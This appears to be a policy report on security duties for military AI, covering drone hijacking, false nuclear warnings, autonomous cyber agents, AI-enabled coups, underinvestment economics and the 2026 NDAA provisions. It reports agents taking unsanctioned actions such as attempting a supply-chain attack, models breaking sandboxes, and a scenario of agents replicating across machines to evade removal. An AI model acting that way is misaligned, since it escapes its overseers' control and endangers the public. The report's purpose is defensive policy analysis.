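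A few munitions can kill many people who are gathered in one place. In January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a hostile target and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Nobody had hijacked the unit, but an attacker who could make a battery near a busy airport misclassify airliners could cause mass harm without controlling a fleet of weapons. Attacks on nuclear power stations, or with drones that carry chemical or biological agents, also depend less on the number of weapons, though Maas and colleagues say research on such drone attacks is still very preliminary.

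Human approval stops a hijack only if the attacker can't forge the approval or deceive the person who gives it. A person can approve each strike when ten drones are in the air, but with 10,000, commanders would probably approve whole areas or classes of target at once. One forged approval could then authorize thousands of strikes.

Defenders' chances improve as an attack goes on. Most small drones can fly for less than an hour, jamming cuts off those that still need a radio link, and troops can shoot them down. But air defence crews would at first mistake the drones for friendly aircraft. A hijacked fleet could plausibly kill hundreds or thousands of people. Killing a million would take far more armed drones within reach of cities than any force is likely to keep ready.

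### False warnings that escalate a conflict

A false warning can cause mass harm even if no weapon is hijacked. Commanders act on false data from a system they rely on, the other side takes their action for an attack and responds, and neither side stops in time. Because the states' own forces then do the killing, fuel and munitions do little to limit the harm. Maas and colleagues consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than drone swarms. They cite research suggesting that even a war with about 100 nuclear weapons could reduce American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20 to 40 percent over five years and expose up to two billion people to famine. Some scientists dispute the climate models behind such figures.

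Leaders can escalate a conflict unintentionally in several ways. In inadvertent escalation, they act on wrong information. In accidental escalation, human, machine and organisational failures combine to cause a launch that nobody properly decided on. In catalytic escalation, a third party tampers with one state's systems and sets off a war between that state and another. Security obligations are most useful against catalytic escalation, because it always involves an intruder.

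On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a training scenario of a large Soviet missile attack as if it were real. Some interceptor aircraft took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

That check worked because the officers still had access to the original sensors. Suppose the satellites and the radars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm on a given day. If they are independent, the chance that both do is 1 in a million. But if one program merges the two feeds before any officer sees them, and that program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of a convincing false alarm is back to about 1 in 1,000. Armed forces want AI to do this kind of merging. They can keep most of the benefit and much of the safety by leaving officers a separate way to see the raw data.

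Few states seem interested in letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and American defence officials have said that a person will always be involved in the decision. The Soviet Union came closest to automating a launch with a system called Perimeter. Once switched on in a crisis, it could launch the arsenal almost automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. The proposed ban on AI launch decisions addresses automated launch but not false data that reaches a human decision-maker. Maas and colleagues point to AI in systems around nuclear command, such as intelligence networks and electrical grids, where tampering could still affect a decision.

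A cyberattack can escalate a conflict even if it damages nothing. When a state uses the same equipment for conventional and nuclear forces, an intruder who only wants to disrupt the conventional side may appear to be preparing a nuclear first strike. This confusion is less likely with Britain, whose nuclear command systems don't support conventional operations.

The main protection is a person with enough time to question the system's output. During the Iran war, officials rechecked a chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship and called off the boarding. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, and a president might have ten minutes or less of that time to decide how to respond. Nobody has a reliable probability for this route to mass harm, because all-out nuclear war has never happened and estimates rest on close calls and expert opinion. But this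 route has the highest potential death toll, and an attacker would need little control over any weapon.

### Cyber agents in critical infrastructure

Dubber and Lazar argue that researchers have paid too much attention to killer robots and distant superintelligence and too little to military AI cyber agents, which would plan and carry out cyber operations entirely on their own. When they wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed one.

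Dubber and Lazar first consider whether AI could carry out a cyberattack on its own. Lockheed Martin's "kill chain" divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. Dubber and Lazar find AI tools that can do each stage alone or nearly alone, except the last, where the agent has to decide what to do inside a messy real network. They think the main remaining problem is combining the tools under a reliable planner.

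They argue that states will aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services gives a state power over its rivals. A small country might also want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates after an enemy has killed its leaders or cut it off from the internet. Competition would push states to deploy agents before testing them fully, and an agent could escape control during an operation or even during development.

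The last step in the argument is replication. A model on one server is easy to switch off, but Dubber and Lazar imagine an agent that spreads copies of itself, splits its model across many machines and stores each piece in several places. Defenders would have to find every piece to be sure the agent was gone.

One objection is that autonomous agents are too fragile and would stall or blunder in unfamiliar conditions. Dubber and Lazar reply that networks are easier to interpret than battlefields, because their data comes in standard, labelled formats. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage without being able to adapt. This is good evidence that simple code can spread beyond its makers' control, but weaker evidence for lasting control of infrastructure, because both programs mainly locked or destroyed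 data on the computers they reached.

The second objection is that copying a large model produces so much traffic that defenders should notice. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being detected in time, and that an agent could put full copies only on suitable machines. They are probably right about copying. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours.

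Running the model is harder because it would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If those chips were in 13 different places and each transfer between them took 50 milliseconds, one token would take about 0.65 seconds, and a million tokens would take more than a week. Dubber and Lazar admit that such delays are a real limit but expect engineers to reduce them within a few years. An agent could tolerate the delay if its task weren't urgent, and a smaller model would need fewer chips. Still, stolen computing power is much scarcer than vulnerable devices, so the "billions" of devices that Dubber and Lazar mention overstate the number of places where such an agent could run.

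Finally, states could ban these agents, much as they have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar reply that cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and that a state can't prove what it has without revealing the flaws its weapons exploit, which would make those weapons useless. Code also leaks, as when a group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools that criminals soon used. Dubber and Lazar also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent. These are good reasons not to rely on a ban alone, but they don't show that a ban would be useless. Dubber and Lazar themselves want states to keep such agents away from proxy groups.

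### What the models could do by 2026

The feasibility claim has held up well. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, where length is the time an expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or roughly tripled each year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or about a sixfold increase each year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

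AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must complete a whole attack. A later version of Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of target Dubber and Lazar worry about.

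But the networks were small, nobody defended them, and the model started with access to them. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. In a real plant, each failed attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice the intruder.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws to gain full control of a hardened operating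 system from an ordinary user account.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, is more cautious. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but none in the hardest category. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra did break into a browser, but with the sandbox switched off.

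The two accounts may disagree partly because they define "hardened" differently. The difference matters less for infrastructure, since many plants run old software that is easier to attack than a modern browser. More reassuringly, Irregular also found that Astra scored 52 percent on tasks about avoiding detection, compared with 51 percent for its predecessor, so an agent that is much better at breaking in isn't necessarily better at hiding.

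Evidence that agents exceed their orders has also grown since 2025. AISI's *Incident Report* describes cyber tests in which the institute gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July 2026, according to the technical report as quoted by Simon Willison. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to help with what was effectively a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real harm.

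Training may reduce this behaviour, but test results differ on how much. OpenAI set traps based on the Hugging Face incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went for them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. A military buyer shouldn't treat a clean result on one test as proof that a model will stay within its orders.

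Replication has the least evidence behind it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face relied on models running on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could stop them once it noticed. No company could do that if the agents used an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

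*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) suggests that within years, AI could automate cyber campaigns that last months. A simple extrapolation gives a similar timeline. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and a three-month campaign takes one person about 520 working hours. The gap is 5.4 doublings, which would take a little over two years at 4.7 months each. AISI warns that its curve isn't a forecast, and longer campaigns may be difficult in ways that short tasks don't test.

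### From intrusion to deaths

Attackers are already interested in industrial equipment. Bengio and colleagues report that state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyber operations. According to Adaptive Security, which sells security services, the NSA, the FBI and three other American agencies warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI to write exploit scripts for Siemens S7 controllers. These small computers run pumps, valves and switches. The agencies described reconnaissance, which is still several steps short of causing an explosion or poisoning a water supply.

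To kill many people, an agent has to understand the physical process well enough to do damage, get past safety devices that may not be on the network, and keep a service down for long enough. Industrial plants differ, so an attack that works on one may fail on the next. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older study from Georgetown University, concluded that modelling a plant with machine learning would help skilled attackers fail less often but do little for less skilled ones. It also described how a model could generate false sensor readings that make a plant damage itself. Newer agents could supply more of the expertise themselves, so the differences between plants would offer less protection.

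Manual control is one of the best protections. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. Longer outages are much more dangerous. In February 2021, a winter storm left more than four million Texas homes without power, many for days. The state counted 246 deaths, most from the cold.

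Dubber and Lazar therefore recommend separating the networks of different services, keeping manual controls and storing essential records offline. Their claim that a rogue agent could do serious damage is much better supported in 2026 than when they made it, but the idea that an agent could survive every attempt to remove it and kill thousands of people is still conjecture.

### Forces that cannot refuse orders

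In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. Forethought argues that AI would remove this check. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed one person, that person could seize power almost alone.

For this to happen, AI first has to become far more capable than it is now, so that it can replace soldiers rather than assist them. Armed forces then have to deploy it widely, perhaps in a hurry because a rival is doing the same. One person or a small group has to gain control of enough of these systems, and the remaining forces have to stay out of the fight. Whoever seizes control doesn't need the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions.

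Someone could gain control of military AI through a command structure that puts the leader's orders above the law, through secret loyalties planted during development, or through hacking. A person with exclusive access to advanced AI could also secretly build a new force. In Forethought's hacking scenario, a president uses superior cyber tools to disable some of the army's robots and impose martial law with the rest.

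Forethought says that today's military systems are neither autonomous nor widespread enough for such a coup. But one of its scenarios doesn't require robots. In it, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, which plotters hack to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often depend on this impression. More than 100,000 people already use Maven, but they can still phone one another and watch the news, and they would probably be suspicious of political advice from a targeting system.

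Physical limits also give some protection. Robots need charging, repair and ammunition, and the people who provide these can refuse even if the robots can't. A usurper therefore has to automate much of this work or act before the workers understand what is happening. Opponents could also cut the command links, which would hurt a centrally controlled army most, unless its machines already had their orders.

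Forethought recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent developers when they design military systems, and that they divide command so that no single person controls enough machines to stage a coup. For instance, certain orders could require approval from several senior officials. Stronger access control would help against hackers and loyalties planted in the AI, but it wouldn't stop a leader whose orders are valid.

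It therefore also proposes that military AI should sometimes refuse orders, even when a commander insists they are legal. This would restore part of the check that soldiers provide, but the rule is hard to specify because courts and governments may disagree about the law during a crisis. It would also create a new vulnerability, because an enemy who convinced the AI that a lawful order was illegal would make it refuse that order.

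## Why might developers and operators underinvest in security unless obliged?

The case for a legal duty rests on the claim that developers and operators who are free to choose will spend less on security than would be best for everyone. Four premises support this claim. First, the worst losses from a compromised military AI system fall on outsiders. If an attacker turned a fleet of drones on a city, most of the dead would be people who had no say in how the army or its suppliers protected the fleet. Second, buyers can't observe how secure a system is, so they don't pay extra for security. Third, developers and operators compete on speed, and security work takes time. Fourth, some of the harm is irreversible, so security can't be left until after a disaster.

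If outsiders bear most of the losses, developers and operators will voluntarily spend too little on security unless something leads them to spend enough, such as customers who insist on good security. The premises about buyers and rivals are meant to show that nothing does. Irreversibility makes underspending more dangerous, though it doesn't make anyone spend less.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

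The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was an accident, but it suggests how losses from a security failure might divide between a vendor and its customers. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the failure cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about a third within weeks but had recovered by November. In the Hugging Face break-in, too, OpenAI chose to resume its tests and another company suffered the intrusion, although OpenAI also lost the use of its research model.

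Developers of military systems may bear even less of the loss. American courts protect military contractors from many lawsuits over designs that the government approved, which weakens liability as an alternative to security rules.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland worked out how much a company should spend on security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). The company spends z, which lowers the probability of a breach, S(z), and it loses L if a breach happens. It wants to make its total expected cost,

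z + S(z)L,

as small as possible. It should keep spending while an extra dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar, and stop where −S′(z)L = 1. Here S′(z) is the rate at which the probability changes with spending.

Suppose the breach probability is S(z) = 0.1/(1 + z/$1 million). A company that spends nothing has a 10 percent risk. The first million halves it, and each further million helps less. With z and L in millions of dollars, the stopping rule gives

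z = √(0.1L) − 1.

A company that stands to lose $100 million should therefore spend √10 − 1, or about $2.2 million, which leaves a 3.2 percent risk. Gordon and Loeb also found that, for the two families of curves they studied, the best spending never exceeds about 37 percent of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing. Here that expected loss is $10 million, so the limit is about $3.7 million. Other researchers have since found curves for which the best spending exceeds this limit.

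Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou included outsiders' losses in the calculation in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015). If a breach would cost society $10 billion, including the company's $100 million, the best amount to spend on security is about $30.6 million, which reduces the risk to 0.32 percent. A loss of $10 billion is a reasonable figure for an attack with mass casualties. The US Department of Transportation valued a life saved at $13.2 million in 2023, so 1,000 deaths would come to about $13 billion.

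The extra $28.5 million would cut society's expected loss by about $285 million but the company's own by less than $3 million. Its shareholders would therefore be more than $25 million worse off if it spent the amount that is best for society.

These results depend on an invented curve. Nobody has measured one for military AI, and a different curve can change the results a lot. Suppose the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, and each reduction in risk costs 100 times as much, so that S(z) = 0.1/(1 + z/$100 million). The company then does best by spending nothing and accepting a 10 percent risk, while society would do best if the company spent about $216 million.

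The model also omits factors that matter for weapons. It uses a fixed probability of attack, but a real attacker who meets a strong defence may try harder or move on to a weaker supplier. It also covers a single company, whereas a military system usually has several suppliers. If five suppliers each have an independent 3.2 percent risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 15 percent. If one supplier eliminated its own risk, the system would still face a 12 percent risk, so each supplier has less reason to spend on security.

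Finally, the model assumes that companies get security by spending money, and that they spend it well. Some of the flaws GAO described in its 2018 review were factory passwords that would have cost almost nothing to change. A larger budget would not have fixed those unless someone had also been responsible for checking for them.

### What buyers can see

George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. Suppose half the suppliers sell a secure drone system that costs $8 million to make and is worth $10 million to the buyer. The other half sell an insecure one that costs $3 million to make and is worth $4 million. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $7 million. At that price the secure suppliers would lose $1 million per sale, so they drop out and the buyer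 gets an insecure system. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore applied this reasoning to software in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006).

Military buyers face this problem. In a survey for *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's October 2026 review of the Pentagon, the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Buyers may also fail to learn from one another. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other federal agencies. It recommended that all four require their officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically, and the agencies agreed.

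But an army can check a product more thoroughly than an ordinary customer can. It can demand training records, write security tests into the contract and hire people to attack the product before it pays. The testers in the 2018 review got into one system within an hour, which suggests that buyers can often detect bad security. Good security is harder to confirm, because a failed break-in may only mean that the testers ran out of time, and a well-hidden backdoor could escape any practical test. The premise that buyers cannot observe security is therefore too strong. They can observe many weaknesses, but only if they pay for independent testing.

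The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Hegseth had already cut the office's staff in 2025, describing some of its functions as redundant. The armed services run their own tests, but they also want their programmes to succeed, so their tests are a poor substitute for an outsider's.

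In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would give the same office the additional job of ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. If Congress accepted both the bill and the budget request, the office would take on this work with a third of its money. Congress may well reject the cut, so for now the proposal is better evidence of the Pentagon's priorities than of how much testing will take place.

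### Rewards for speed

Competition can make companies skip security work even when they would all prefer that everyone did it. Suppose two developers compete for a contract that would earn the winner $100 million. Thorough security work costs each developer $10 million and takes several months. If both do it or both skip it, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips it, that one delivers first and wins. A winner that skipped the work can expect to lose $40 million in later breaches.

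If both developers do the work, each can expect to earn $40 million, which is half of the $100 million, less the cost of the work. If both skip it, each can expect $30 million. If only one skips it, that developer can expect $60 million and the other can expect to lose $10 million. Each developer therefore does better by skipping the work, whatever the other does. Compared with both skipping it, a rule requiring both to do the work would leave each $10 million better off, before counting any benefit to outsiders.

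The buyer creates this problem by choosing whoever delivers first. If it refused to consider any system that had not passed a security test, developers would still race, but they could not win by skipping security work. The buyer's priorities therefore matter. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set new timelines for development and made the "objectivity" of models a primary criterion for buying them, according to GAO. In a speech that month, Hegseth called military AI a race and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than imperfect alignment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. He was talking about alignment, meaning how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend, rather than security, but a tight deadline also leaves less time to prevent break-ins.

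Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) quotes a letter of 21 September in which three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, objected that the agencies had put faster adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. The senators belong to the opposition, and Hegseth's argument has some force, because soldiers can die if a system arrives six months late. A commander at war may reasonably accept a higher risk of a breach to get it sooner. The argument is much weaker when the people who bear the risk live in another country, or when the delay would be only a few weeks.

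### Harm that cannot be undone

Companies often wait for a breach before they spend more on security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options* (2003) that waiting can be rational, because a company learns something from a breach about the threat it faces.

Suppose a protective measure costs $5 million and there is a 50 percent chance that an attacker is interested. If a company waits to buy the measure until after a first breach, its expected cost is 0.5 × (B + $5 million), where B is the cost of the breach. Waiting is cheaper than buying now if B is below $5 million. If B is $100 million, waiting costs an expected $52.5 million.

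The first breach of a military AI system could be one that operators can't recover from, such as the theft of a model's weights or an attack that kills people. Operators can recover from many other breaches, and may learn something useful from them. How serious a breach could be depends on the system, which is a reason to protect the weights of a dangerous model more strictly than the software of an unarmed camera drone.

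A company that expected to bear all the costs of an irreversible breach would have a strong reason to act early, but that reason weakens when outsiders bear most of them. If $98 million of a $100 million loss falls on other people, the company counts only its own $2 million and waits.

### How the Pentagon has treated its own guidelines

GAO's October 2026 review gives a rare view of how a military treats safeguards it is largely free to neglect. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, the Air Force, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey covered six "Responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo, which call for measures including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department had signalled that people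 should follow the tenets, but that they are "not a department instruction".

The survey ran from June to August 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the full breakdown of answers. Four of the ten respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified risks of using the system in operations. The four that had not deserve at least as much concern, because finding risks in a targeting system is part of a team's job. However, all ten had taken at least one step towards the tenet on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

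The Pentagon has given few resources to the people who promote the tenets. Its Responsible AI Division received authority for ten posts in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being reorganised. By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for putting the tenets into practice.

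A council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its organisers were busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four of the ten organisations said that during the gap they had run into problems that cooperation could have helped with. The Marine Corps also said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where some of the most sensitive projects operate.

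The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing shortage. It had not carried them out by 22 October, but GAO had published the review only eight days earlier, so the delay means little.

The sample is too small to support a claim about the whole department. The Pentagon counted 378 AI projects in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher, so GAO's ten projects are less than 3 percent of them. GAO did not pick the ten at random, and even in a random sample, four answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when a team may not have decided how to monitor the system.

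The tenets are also not security standards. How closely a project follows them doesn't determine how good its passwords and encryption are or how easy it is to break into. The review is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon understaffs voluntary safeguards and applies them unevenly, but only indirect evidence about how easily someone could hijack its systems.

### Thirty years of postponed maintenance

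Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defence command, offered more direct evidence on security. He also leads the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network. He told a conference on 10 September 2026 that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). Officers understand what it means for a tank or a ship to be ready for battle, he said, but have not thought of networks and data in the same way. He wants upgrades installed when they become available. He also wants network staff to prove regularly that they can do their jobs, as soldiers do at the firing range, according to MeriTalk's *Stanton Calls for Weapon-System Mindset to Improve Cyber Readiness*.

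The Washington Post reported on the speech a week later. Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), which relays the Post's article, says the money had gone to advanced weapons instead. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, agreed that the department had long treated network security as an afterthought. We would expect this from the premise about buyers, because a minister or a member of Congress can see a new missile but can't see whether someone has updated a server.

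Stanton also spoke of a tenfold rise in vulnerabilities, but the two accounts differ on what he meant. Raw Story says the rise was within the Pentagon's own networks. DefenseScoop reports that he meant the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix. DefenseScoop is more reliable here because it covered the speech directly, though neither account gives a starting date or a count. AI may also have uncovered flaws that had been there for years, which would make the networks easier to attack without meaning that the Pentagon's software had become ten times worse.

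Stanton also noted that defenders used to concentrate on the most serious flaws, but AI can now help an attacker combine several minor ones into a serious attack. A repair that officials once had good reason to postpone may therefore be urgent now. Their past spending on maintenance may have been reasonable at the time, even if the same amount is too low today.

Stanton heads the agency that would do much of the maintenance, so he has an interest in a larger budget for it. Some other evidence is less bleak than his speech. Raw Story cites a 2025 GAO review of 24 Pentagon IT programmes, in which two had no strategy for managing cybersecurity risks and four had no plans for stronger defences. Most of the programmes had both, although having a strategy is much easier than carrying it out.

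Delay can come from caution as well as from a wish to save money. Stanton himself won't allow AI agents on the network unless their operators understand what the agents are doing, because a changed setting could cut off soldiers' radios during a fight. Hasty upgrades carry some of the same danger.

### Does a military already pay for its own failures?

Armies have strong reasons of their own to protect their weapons. A hijacked drone may kill soldiers on its own side, and a force that loses its air defences in a battle may lose the war. Few companies face comparable risks, so the example of a company with $100 million at stake overstates how much an army would underinvest in security.

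The same model gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. If the military would bear $2 billion of the $10 billion loss, it would serve its own interests best by spending about $13.1 million, which leaves a 0.71 percent risk. That is far below the company's 3.2 percent, but more than twice the 0.32 percent that would be best for society.

Civilians, allies and other states would bear much of the rest. The Patriot battery in Kuwait killed a British crew, and the Iranian air defence unit killed airline passengers. The same people would have died if an attacker had caused the misclassification. In a war that began with a false warning, many of the victims could live in countries that had no part in the dispute. Governments do care about their allies and often about foreign civilians, but they usually give these losses less weight than their own.

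The officials who decide on security also rarely suffer the consequences of a failure. A programme manager who skips a test can meet this year's deadline, while any resulting breach may come years later, under someone else's command. Stanton's account suggests that these incentives can lead to long neglect. The Pentagon put off maintaining its networks for decades, even though it depends on them and would suffer much of the damage from an attack.

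Secrecy makes it harder for the people at risk to demand better security. An ally that shares airspace with American drones can't easily find out whether the drones' command links are secure, and the public has no way to compare how carefully different forces protect their systems. The secrecy serves a good purpose, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. Congress, GAO and the Pentagon's test office can still provide some scrutiny because they have access to classified material. But these are American institutions, and allies and foreign civilians have no vote on what they inspect or how much funding they receive.

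## What do existing rules require?

In December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for military AI, but it set no deadline for the rules that will bind companies. Defence contractors already have security duties, though in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside audits meant to check compliance. The European Union's AI law excludes military systems, and US state laws mostly require developers to publish and follow their own plans. The United Nations principle on securing autonomous weapons isn't binding.

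### Sections 1512 and 1513

The order to write rules is in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, Congress's annual defence policy bill, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 governs the Pentagon's own conduct, and section 1513 governs its suppliers.

Section 1512 gave the defense secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a department-wide policy for securing AI. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires the policy to address attacks including prompt injection, model tampering and supply chain attacks. The policy must also cover model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers, and serialization attacks, in which loading a model file runs code that an attacker has hidden in it. It must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring as well.

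The list covers most of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. But section 1512 doesn't specify how well a system has to resist them, so a policy that required one prompt injection test before each purchase would arguably comply.

Section 1513 applies to any organisation that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon under a contract or other agreement. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) gives the full definition of what these organisations must protect, which includes source code, training data, the methods for building the system, the software for evaluating it, and "numerical parameters (including model weights)". Naming the weights is important because older contractor rules protect the government's information, and a commercial model's weights usually belong to its developer.

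The secretary must write a security framework that covers insider threats, data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and accidental exposure. He must then change the Pentagon's contracting rules, or do something similar, to require suppliers to follow it.

The definition depends on an agreement with the Pentagon, so on a literal reading section 1513 doesn't cover a developer that sells its model only to an integrator. The Pentagon could close this gap by requiring the integrator to pass the duties on to the developer, as defence contracts often do with subcontractors. It can't do that with a developer that has no military customers, however dangerous its model is. The section also doesn't cover police forces or their suppliers.

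Section 1513's strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which attackers would most like to reach, and must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". In American law, national security systems are government systems that handle intelligence or classified information, command military forces or form an integral part of a weapon, so a Pentagon targeting network already qualifies. Section 1513 would extend similar protection to a company's own computers, which hold the weights long before the Pentagon receives a copy. But "similar" is open to interpretation, and unlike the security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, the section doesn't define an attacker that the protection must stop.

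The secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and a secretary who takes the same view of security could write light requirements for most suppliers without breaking the law. The strictest tier limits this freedom somewhat, but he could write demanding rules for that tier and then assign very few systems to it.

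Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that section 1513 sets no deadline for implementing either the framework or the contractor rules. The framework must include a timetable, but the secretary can choose the dates. The note compares this with an earlier contractor security programme, which began with a provision in the NDAA for 2020. Its first phase started in November 2025, nearly six years after that law. At the same pace, the AI rules would reach contracts around November 2031.

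Congress did give the Pentagon deadlines for two reports: an update on section 1513, due by 16 June 2026, and a review of the department's AI security practices under section 1512, due by 31 August. The review had to identify gaps, assess the risks of both authorised and unauthorised AI software, and list any further powers or money the department needs. In early August, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, described the review as still to come. There is no public confirmation that Congress has received either document. This is only weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadlines, because both documents go to congressional committees and neither section requires anyone to publish them. Without confirmation, suppliers and the public can't tell how far the work has got.

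The same law contains several narrower security provisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1507 bars the secretary from eliminating certain cyber test teams without first giving Congress a certification. Teams like these found the flaws GAO described in 2018. Section 1533 creates a group to develop a common method for assessing AI models, including their security, before the department buys or builds them.

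Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, or from anywhere in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, unless the secretary grants a waiver. This is simple to enforce, but a supplier's nationality is a poor guide to whether its model contains a backdoor, because an American model can also learn one from poisoned web pages. Section 6601 addresses security more directly by requiring the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, but developers don't have to follow it.

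### The suspended audits

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build the AI rules as an extension of its existing security programmes, as far as feasible. It names one of them, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information on their own networks. The Pentagon created CMMC in 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), but the rule establishing it did not take effect until 16 December 2024 (Federal Register, 2025).

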